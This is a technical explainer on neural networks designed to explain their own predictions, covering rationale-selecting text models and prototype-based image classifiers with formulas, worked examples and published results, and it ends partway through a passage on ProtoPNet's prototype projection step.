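# Neural networks built to explain themselves, and where their explanations fail

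## What it means to build an explanation into a model

A built-in explanation is computed by a neural network on the way to its prediction, and the network bases the prediction on it. The explanation may be a few words picked out of a film review, a few stored pictures of birds that resemble parts of a new picture, or a handful of named properties with a weight on each. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces by probing a trained model. Both kinds address the problem that neural networks often predict well, but a doctor or a judge who looks inside one finds only long lists of numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for models with built-in explanations.

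### How a neural network makes a prediction

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes the results on. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last list before the prediction might hold 512 numbers. The part of the network that produces this last list is called the encoder, and the list is called an internal vector. The final layer then usually takes a weighted sum of the internal vector for each possible class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum.

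An encoder maps each input to a vector, which is a point in a latent space. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in this space. Its individual coordinates don't have to correspond to anything a person has a word for.

Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on examples with known answers. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss changes when that weight changes a little. A training program computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

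Designers who want more than accuracy add a regularizer, a second term in the loss that penalises models they do not want. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of choosing a model made of if-then rules by minimising the share of misclassified training examples plus λ times the size of the model. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it raises training accuracy by at least one percentage point. If a list of 5 rules errs on 20% of the examples and a list of 12 rules errs on 18%, the short list has the lower loss, at 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 against 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

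The same calculus gives the gradient of the output with respect to each input pixel, which shows which pixels would move the prediction most if they changed slightly. People can draw this gradient as a heat map to explain the network, or use it to compute an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberate change to the input that alters the output or the explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites image classifiers that made mistakes after changes no person could see.

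### Explaining afterwards or by design

Lipton divides the field into work on transparency, which is about how a model works, and post-hoc work, which is about what else we can learn from the model. Post-hoc methods include heat maps (known as saliency maps), small linear models fitted to a network's behaviour around one input, and second networks trained to write a sentence of justification. None of these methods changes the original model, so they don't reduce its accuracy. They may be the only option for a model that is already trained, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concede in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

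The weakness of post-hoc explanations is that they need not reflect the model's computation. Lipton warns that a saliency map may look quite different after a single pixel has moved. A text generator trained on human explanations will produce sentences like the ones people write, regardless of how the classifier reached its decision. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the saliency maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so knowing which parts of an image a network uses does not reveal how it uses them.

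*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, traces these problems to a common cause. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, while post-hoc methods assume structure that training never created. For example, one popular method blanks out a word and records how the output changes. If the model never saw blanks during training, the change partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, so the word's importance remains unclear.

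### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's paper is the best-known defence of building the explanation into the model. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust any particular explanation.

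Even if an explanation model matched every output of the original model, it could compute those outputs differently. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Since race correlates with both in the data, an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", but this would be a false account of how the original model works. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions, when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

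Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less accurately, at least for structured data whose features already mean something. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain a mistake.

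Rudin also gives a reason to expect such simple models elsewhere. Finite data often allow many different models to perform about equally well, and a large, varied set of good models probably includes a readable one. Even if such a model exists, this argument provides no method for finding it, and the search can be computationally hard.

The case carries over only partly to neural networks. Rudin accepts that a short list of raw features makes no sense for images, and a rule list over pixels would be useless. Decision trees do not fit into gradient-based training either, as Ji and colleagues point out, so they cannot learn together with an encoder. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. She counts the comparisons as real explanations because the network computes its answer from them. These networks are still less transparent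 than the three rules. A person can read the whole rule list, from the age on the form to the prediction, but can read only the last stage of the image network, because the encoder that produces the comparisons is as opaque as any other.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification, and that models described this way should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

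### The linear model as a standard

The model that most designers of built-in explanations try to imitate is much older than neural networks. Imagine a linear model that estimates the monthly rent of a flat in euros. It starts from 300 and adds a contribution for each of three features. For one flat the sum might look like this:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (m²) | 50 | +12 | +600 |
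| Distance from the centre (km) | 3 | −40 | −120 |
| Balcony (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | +90 | +90 |

The estimate is 300 + 600 − 120 + 90 = 870. The table is both the explanation and the computation. A reader can use it to calculate that the same flat without a balcony would come to 780, and the model will give the same result. The landlord's surname can't have affected the estimate, because it isn't an input to the model.

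Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why such a model is readable. Its features are tied to things somebody observed, each weight shows how much its feature adds or subtracts, and the contributions are summed, so a reader can consider each one separately. In Lipton's terms, which the field still uses, a model is simulatable if a person can carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still counts linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of a weight show its feature's contribution.

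Linearity alone does not guarantee either property. Nobody can follow a sum over ten thousand features, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model. A feature's weight also depends on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Either sign would correctly describe its own model, but neither alone would show how vaccination affects people.

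If we replace the three features in the example with the 512 numbers of an internal vector and keep the arithmetic, every contribution is still exact and the sum still gives the prediction. But the result no longer explains the prediction, because nobody can learn anything from "coordinate 207 contributed +0.8". The final layer of many ordinary classifiers already works this way. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) uses this similarity to challenge models that predict from selected words, because both the selected words and the internal vector are condensed features on which a later stage bases its prediction. An explanation therefore has to be short and made of parts that people understand, as well as being the cause of the prediction.

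### The common form and its guarantee

Most built-in explanations fit one scheme. From an input x the model computes an explanation e, and from the explanation it computes a prediction y:

e = s(x), y = p(e)

The designs differ in what e contains. Selector-predictor models pass on only a few words of a text. Prototype networks pass on a list of similarities between the input and examples learned in training. Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, keep the weighted sum of the linear model but compute the features and their weights separately for each input. Concept bottleneck models estimate properties that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and predict from the estimates. Madsen and colleagues place a similar stage inside a language model, just before the layer that scores possible words, and keep a separate remainder for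 whatever the named concepts miss.

The guarantee is easiest to see in the first design. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a selector that keeps only the word "amazing" from a review and a predictor that has learned to give "amazing" the highest score. If one review praises the acting and another complains about the length, but the selector reduces both to "amazing", the predictor must give both the same score. In general, if s(x) = s(x′), then p(s(x)) = p(s(x′)), however complicated p is, because p has no access to anything e leaves out.

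Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that they can show a user the selected text as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other text available. This argument depends on e being the only route from the input to the prediction. A heat map of the attention weights that many language models assign to words resembles a selection, but the internal vector at the position of "amazing" may already contain information from every other word in the review, so a high weight there does not single out the word. A selector-predictor model avoids this problem because its predictor receives only the selected words and processes them from scratch.

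Jain and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their own method. The guarantee does not explain why the model selected this text. The selector also receives the whole review, so a discarded sentence may have influenced which words were passed on, even though it cannot reach the predictor directly. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that a person needs to understand both how an explanation was produced and how it leads to the output. In the rent model, the first question doesn't come up, because the floor area was measured with a tape measure and any tenant can repeat the measurement. When s is a neural network, understanding how it produced the explanation is as hard as the problem that built-in explanations were meant to solve.

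The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor p uses its input. A reader takes "amazing" as praise, but the associations p learned for the word in training may not amount to praise.

### Faithful to the model, convincing to people

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge receives a recidivism prediction with a persuasive explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, since an obviously poor one would at least make the judge cautious.

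User studies can favour an explanation that misreports what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors. Yet the highlights would misreport what the model relied on in every case. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness.

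For built-in explanations, faithfulness itself needs dividing. Madsen and colleagues treat a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that people read. Causal faithfulness concerns the variable, and means that the explanation correctly states which variables the prediction depended on and how. Semantic faithfulness concerns the description, and means that the words given to people correctly say what the variable carries.

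The rent model can fail in the second way without failing in the first. Suppose a clerk filled the column "distance from the centre (km)" with travel times in units of ten minutes. The model would still subtract 40 for each unit, so lowering the entry from 3 to 2 would raise the estimate by 40, as the table implies. But the explanation would mislead a tenant who lives far out beside a fast railway line, because the model is using travel time rather than distance. Madsen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The reported contribution of the variable is correct, but the label explains only part of it.

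The common form supports only the causal half. It fixes where the prediction came from, but the label on each variable is a separate claim about what the encoder learned. To check a causal claim, one changes a variable and compares the result with the effect predicted from the explanation, which requires no human judgment. To check a label, one needs inputs in which the named property is present or absent, and people or records to say which. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also makes readers part of the standard. Its "aligned" faithfulness requires an explanation to be true of the model in the sense in which people will understand it.

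## Models that select words and predict only from them, 2016 to 2020

A selector-predictor model explains its prediction with words from the input. This seems to avoid the problem of labels, because the reader sees the same words the predictor received, such as "amber". Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) set out the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and tested it mainly on beer reviews. They call the selected words a rationale and require them to be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction. The model is trained only on reviews and their star ratings, without annotations showing which words to select.

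The names of the two parts vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", but *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such models, uses "encoder" for the selector.

### The mask and its penalties

The selector reads the whole review in both directions with a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. For each word, it computes the probability of keeping it, then draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) accordingly. The draws form a mask z = (z₁, …, zₗ) over the l words of the review x. In the simpler version, the draws are independent. A second version conditions each draw on the earlier ones, which helps it select whole phrases.

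The predictor is another network with its own weights. It receives only the words whose mask value is 1 and outputs a rating, rescaled from 0–5 stars to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{z∼q(z|x)} [ (p(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| ]

In this formula, y is the reviewer's rating, p(z, x) is the prediction from the selected words, q(z|x) is the probability that the selector gives to the mask z, and E is the average over masks drawn from q. The outer sum runs over all training reviews. The terms in the brackets are the squared error, a length penalty that adds λ₁ for every selected word, and a continuity penalty that adds λ₂ each time the mask switches between 0 and 1. A single phrase in the middle of a text causes two switches, however long it is, and three scattered words cause six.

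Lei and colleagues describe a rationale as words that lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, but their objective compares the output with the reviewer's rating rather than with a full-text prediction. This pair of networks therefore bases its own prediction on the selected words, which do not explain a separate network that read the whole review.

### One sentence with numbers

Take the invented sentence "Pours a lovely deep amber but the smell is faint", from a reviewer who gave the beer's appearance four stars out of five, so that y = 0.80. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, four possible masks might have these costs (the predictions are invented too):

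| Selected words | Mask | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Continuity penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely deep amber | 0011100000 | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
| lovely, amber, smell | 0010100100 | 0.76 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | 0.0061 |
| the whole sentence | 1111111111 | 0.80 | 0.0000 | 0.0030 | 0.0000 | 0.0030 |
| nothing | 0000000000 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 |

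The phrase "lovely deep amber" has the lowest total loss, even though the whole sentence gives a perfect prediction. The margin is small because the sentence is short. An average review in the beer data has 145 words, and keeping all of them would add a penalty of 145 × 0.0003 = 0.0435, five times the average squared error of a good network that reads everything. Training with these penalties therefore makes the selector unlikely to keep a whole review.

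### Why a hard choice blocks the gradient

Training the selector requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the selector's weights. Suppose the selector gives "amber" a probability of 0.60 and draws a 1. If a small change in the weights raises the probability to 0.601, the draw stays the same, so the predictor receives the same words and the loss does not change. The gradient through the mask is therefore zero almost everywhere. At the few points where the mask flips, the loss jumps and has no gradient.

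The average cost over all masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But computing it exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible mask, and a review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, or about 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues instead estimate the gradient with a method in the style of REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Write c(z) for the cost of a mask and θ for the selector's weights. The weights affect the cost only through the choice of mask, so

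∂/∂θ Σ_z c(z) q(z|x) = Σ_z c(z) ∂q(z|x)/∂θ = Σ_z c(z) q(z|x) ∂log q(z|x)/∂θ = E_z [ c(z) ∂log q(z|x)/∂θ ]

The second step works because the derivative of log q is the derivative of q divided by q. The final expression is an average over masks that the selector draws, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few masks, running the predictor on each, multiplying each loss by the gradient of that mask's log-probability, and averaging the results. The predictor doesn't need this method because it has an ordinary gradient once a mask is fixed.

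Suppose the selector in the example draws "lovely deep amber", with a cost of 0.0025, and "lovely, amber, smell", with a cost of 0.0061. The update includes a term that lowers each mask's probability, weighted by the mask's cost, so the term for the second mask has more than twice the weight. Over many updates, masks with below-average cost gain probability. The estimate is noisy, though, because a single number serves as feedback on every word in the mask. The cost of 0.0061 doesn't show that "smell" was the mistake and "lovely" was not. In the experiments, both versions of the selector picked poor rationales during the early passes through the data and then improved sharply.

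### The beer reviews

The data came from about 1.5 million reviews on the website BeerAdvocate, with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and taste. People who like how a beer looks tend to like how it smells, and the ratings of two aspects correlate at 63.5% on average. A model trained on such data can learn to predict the rating of one aspect from words about another. Lei and colleagues therefore selected, for each aspect, 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of that aspect's rating. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50% even after this selection. The results below therefore come from data in which the researchers had deliberately weakened the most obvious misleading correlation.

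The researchers tested on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspects that each sentence covers. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. The comparison models were a linear support vector machine over single words and word pairs, and a network that averages over all words with attention weights. The researchers took the highest-weighted words from each.

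| Model | Appearance (13–14% of words) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, dependent draws | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

In a review of average length, the selector kept about 20 words for appearance and 10 for smell, and nearly all of them came from the right sentences, although it learned only from ratings. But the annotations cover whole sentences, so selecting "the" from a sentence about smell scores as well as selecting "excellent". The scores therefore show that the selector found the right part of the review, but not whether it found the words that express the opinion. They also measure agreement with people, which is evidence more of plausibility than of faithfulness.

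The best network that read the full text predicted ratings with a mean squared error of 0.0087, or a typical error of just under half a star. Lei and colleagues report the joint model's error only in a graph, where it comes close to the full-text result using a small share of the words.

A second test used AskUbuntu, a forum for questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one, and the score was mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions rank near the top. Using the full body of each question gave a score of 53.0, and using the title gave 60.0. A selector that kept 11.6% of the words scored 54.6, and one that kept about a third scored 55.6. Cutting the body text slightly improved the score in this test, probably because the bodies were full of irrelevant detail.

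### A mask that lets gradients through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, kept the two networks and replaced the coin toss. They wanted a random variable that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still has a usable gradient, and they built one from the Kumaraswamy distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The selector computes a and b for each word. The mask value then follows in four steps:

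1. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into a Kumaraswamy value, k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
3. Stretch the range so that it extends a little beyond 0 and 1, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Clip the result: h = min(1, max(0, t)).

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, which clips to h = 0, so the model drops the word. A draw of u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08, which clips to h = 1. A draw of u = 0.5 gives h = 0.575. Over all draws, h is exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time.

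The random draw u does not depend on the network's weights, and for a fixed u the value t changes smoothly with a and b. The training program can therefore compute the gradient through the mask by ordinary backpropagation. Clipped draws contribute a gradient of zero, but unclipped draws still provide a gradient for training, so the method does not need REINFORCE.

In exchange, the model can now keep a word in part. A word with h = 0.575 reaches the predictor with its vector scaled down to 57.5%. At test time, the model drops each word, keeps it fully or keeps it in part, whichever is most likely. A highlight can therefore include words whose vectors were scaled down to almost nothing, and only words with h at exactly 0 are guaranteed to have played no part in the prediction.

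The new variable also gave the designers control over the length of the rationale. With the 2016 model, they had to try different values of λ₁ until the model selected the desired share of words. The probability that h is 0 has an exact formula, so Bastings and colleagues can compute the expected number of selected words, Σᵢ (1 − P(hᵢ = 0)), without sampling. They choose a target, such as 13% of the text, and training raises the penalty weight λ while the expected selection is above the target and lowers it while the selection is below, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. When they tried this with the older coin-toss model, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

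On the beer reviews, the new model reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate when selecting the same shares of the text as before. The 2016 model, as reimplemented in the same paper, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%. The network that read the full text still had the lowest error in predicting the ratings.

Bastings and colleagues also classified single sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Using about 40% of the words, the new model got 45.84% of the test sentences right, compared with 42.22% for the coin-toss model and 47.4% (± 0.8) for a full-text network. The new model reached full-text performance on the validation sentences but fell about 1.5 points short on the test sentences, though they describe it as reaching full-text performance. The words it dropped were mostly ones people had marked as neutral.

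The model in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) keeps or drops whole sentences rather than individual words. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still calls the 2016 design the standard framework, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains a selector and a predictor together. Both draw their masks with Gumbel-Softmax, another way of making random choices that gradients can pass through.

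### FRESH: cut first, then train

Jain and colleagues gave up joint training altogether. They had found the 2016 model hard to train: on film-review sentences, five runs that differed only in their random starting point scored anywhere from 0.49 to 0.83. They also had to search through 20 settings of the two penalties, and both joint models tended to select either everything or nothing. (A later paper by Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, adds that joint training can create false correlations between the selected words and the label, even in clean data.)

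Their alternative is called FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to give every word an importance score. Jain and colleagues took the scores either from the classifier's attention weights or from the gradient of its output.
2. Cut each text down to a fixed share of its words. One rule keeps the highest-scoring words wherever they stand, and the other keeps the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
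3. Train a second classifier on the cut texts alone. This one makes the final predictions.

All the classifiers start from BERT or one of its variants, which are language models already trained on large amounts of text. The first classifier finishes training before the second begins, so no gradient has to pass through the step that selects words, and the method needs neither REINFORCE nor a special random variable.

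The importance scores come from the kind of post-hoc method whose faithfulness is in doubt. Jain and colleagues accept this because the scores only decide which words to keep. They claim faithfulness by construction only for the second classifier, which never sees the other words. This guarantee does not cover the quality of the selection, since a random selection would also produce faithful explanations, though probably worse predictions.

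Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a full-text classifier on five datasets. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. The best possible score is 1.

| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Best FRESH variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of film-review sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
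| AGNews: topic of news items | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference: treatment effects in trial abstracts | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Movies: sentiment of full film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC: whether an answer about a passage is true | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is largest on SST, where a fifth of an average sentence gives the second classifier only three or four words to read. On full film reviews it still has more than 200 words and loses almost nothing. The last column shows the best of four variants for each dataset, and the choice of variant matters, since the variants with gradient scores reached only 0.70 and 0.68 on SST. The best FRESH variant for each dataset did better than the researchers' version of the 2016 model on four datasets and about equally well on AGNews.

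Jain and colleagues then replaced the second classifier with people. For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages, three crowd workers each read an extract and guessed the label. With unbroken passages selected by FRESH, the workers were right on 92% of the film reviews and 69% of the MultiRC texts, against 99% and 87% with passages that people had marked. Jain and colleagues conclude that their rationales are reasonably plausible, but random passages of the same length gave 84% and 65%, only eight and four points lower than FRESH. A film review probably repeats its verdict often enough for almost any long extract to reveal it, so much of the workers' success did not depend on the selection.

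### What the designers believed they had secured

MIT's 2016 announcement, *Making computers explain themselves* (MIT News), promised a training technique that would reveal the basis for a system's decisions. The selected words were meant to serve as evidence for those decisions. Lei, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Asking computers to explain their decisions* (2016), said that doctors distrust machine learning largely because it offers no evidence.

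By 2020 the claim was narrower and more exact. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, researchers accepted a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) used the guarantee to test other explanations in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*. They trained the 2016 model on beer reviews and then used post-hoc methods to rank the words by how much they had mattered to its predictions. After discarding reviews in which the selected words might carry hidden signals about the rest, they treated every unselected word as having contributed nothing. A post-hoc method was therefore wrong if it ranked such a word first, even if people found its answer plausible. On the smell ratings, LIME, a widely used method that fits a small linear model around one input, made this mistake in 14.8%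 of the reviews.

Splitting the model into a selector and a predictor also seemed to have practical uses. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes these uses, then questions whether the models can support them. Someone disputing a decision could object that the selector left out an important word or that the selected words do not support the outcome. A developer could trace an error to the selector if it missed the relevant passage, or to the predictor if the passage was right but the prediction was wrong.

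## Networks that classify by comparison with learned examples, 2017 to 2019

A reader can understand the evidence for a beer rating when it consists of the words "lovely deep amber", but a highlighted patch of a photograph shows only the evidence's location. Prototype networks also compare each new image with examples learned in training. They measure how close the image is to each stored example and predict using only those measurements. Rudin co-wrote the papers describing two such designs, the first tested mainly on small pictures such as handwritten digits and the second on photographs of birds and cars.

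### Prototypes that a decoder can draw

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, started from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder f compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder g rebuilds the image from that vector. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder turns the 784 pixels of a digit into 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, which are vectors of 40 numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. It classifies an image x in four steps:

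1. Encode the image as z = f(x).
2. Compute the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each prototype pⱼ.
3. Multiply the 15 distances by a table of weights and add them up, which gives one total for each of the ten digits.
4. Turn the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results.

These steps do not use the decoder. But a prototype has the same form as an encoded image, so the decoder can turn it into a picture, which is what people see.

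The third step works largely by elimination, since its inputs are distances rather than similarities. The prototype that the decoder draws as a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the digit 0, so an image far from this prototype gets a very low total for 0. For one handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three that look like a 6, and the network gave 6 a probability of 99.99%. A drawing doesn't always show which digit its prototype affects most, so it has to be read alongside the weights. One prototype looks like a 2, but distance from it lowers the totals for 7 (weight −4.82) and 8 (−4.14) more than the total for 2 (−2.69).

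Training minimises a loss with four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

Here m is the number of prototypes and n the number of training images. E is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. R is the squared difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it, so minimizing R trains the decoder to reconstruct images accurately. R₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image. If the decoder's output changes smoothly, the decoded prototype should then look much like the reconstruction of that image. R₂ pulls every encoded training image towards some prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

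Li and colleagues removed R₁ and R₂ in a second experiment, in which the network recognised the viewing angle of computer-drawn cars. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled one another, and the set did not cover the range of inputs.

The network classified 99.22% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly. A version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes reached 99.24%, and a plain convolutional network reached 99.23%, so the network with prototypes misclassified one or two more images than the alternatives. MNIST is an easy test, though, and the gap was wider on the car images, at 93.5% against 94.2%.

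The paper describes its explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This is true of the distances and weights, but not of the drawings, which come from a decoder that the network doesn't use to make its predictions. The explanation also depends on the assumption that images close together in latent space look alike to people.

### From whole images to parts of images

The decoder was also a practical obstacle. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, report that it failed to draw realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. Their network, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), does without one. Its prototypes stand for parts of images, such as a head or a wing, and each belongs to one class. It classifies a photograph as follows:

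1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. A prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell. The network computes the squared distance from every prototype to each of the 49 cells, which the paper calls patches.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
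4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, a step known as max-pooling.
5. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to a total for each class, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula for the score of prototype pⱼ:

gⱼ = max over patches z of log[ (‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The logarithm gives close matches much higher scores than loose ones. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.61, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69.

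### One bird with numbers

Suppose the network has to decide whether a photograph shows a cardinal or a summer tanager, another red bird. This example uses three prototypes per species, instead of the ten that Chen and colleagues used, to keep the sum short. The distances are invented, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Score | Added to cardinal | Added to tanager |
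|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal, crest | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Cardinal, black face | 0.03 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 0 |
| Cardinal, tail | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Tanager, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0 | 3.04 |
| Tanager, head | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Tanager, tail | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| **Total** | | | **9.93** | **5.90** |

Softmax turns the lead of 4.03 into a probability of about 98% for the cardinal. As with the rent model, a reader can remove one item and recompute the total. Without the crest, the cardinal's total would fall to 5.32, below the tanager's. But the 0.01 beside "crest" is the output of a deep network, not a direct measurement. The name "crest" also comes from a reader, because ProtoPNet learns from photographs labeled only by species.

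In the paper's own example, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against the head prototype of its species and 4.392 against the wing prototype.

### Shaping the latent space

Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, and minimises the cross-entropy plus λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep, where

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over own-class prototypes pⱼ, min over patches z of xᵢ, ‖z − pⱼ‖²

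Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over other-class prototypes pⱼ, min over patches z of xᵢ, ‖z − pⱼ‖²

The clustering loss, Clst, is low when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. For the cardinal above, it is 0.01, the distance to the crest prototype. The separation loss, Sep, is the negative of the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, so it falls as that distance grows. For the cardinal, it is −0.05, because the nearest such prototype is the tanager's wing, at a distance of 0.05. Separation discourages prototypes of features that many species share. For example, if a tanager prototype represented red feathers, every cardinal image would have a patch close to it, which would raise the loss.

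During the first pass through this stage, the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for all others. With these weights, the cardinal's total would be 9.93 − 0.5 × 5.90 = 6.98, and the tanager's would be 0.94. The negative weights lower a species' total when the bird resembles another species, but they also make part of the explanation negative, because the bird is classified as a cardinal partly for not looking like a tanager. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid such reasoning in the finished model. The third stage therefore freezes everything except the final weights and penalises the size of those that link a prototype to another class, which pushes them from −0.5 towards 0.

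### Replacing each prototype with a real patch

Between these two stages comes projection. After the first stage, a prototype is still a free vector that need not match any photograph. The training program compares it with every patch of every training image of its class and overwrites it with the nearest one:

pⱼ ← the patch z, among all training patches of the class, with the smallest ‖z − pⱼ‖

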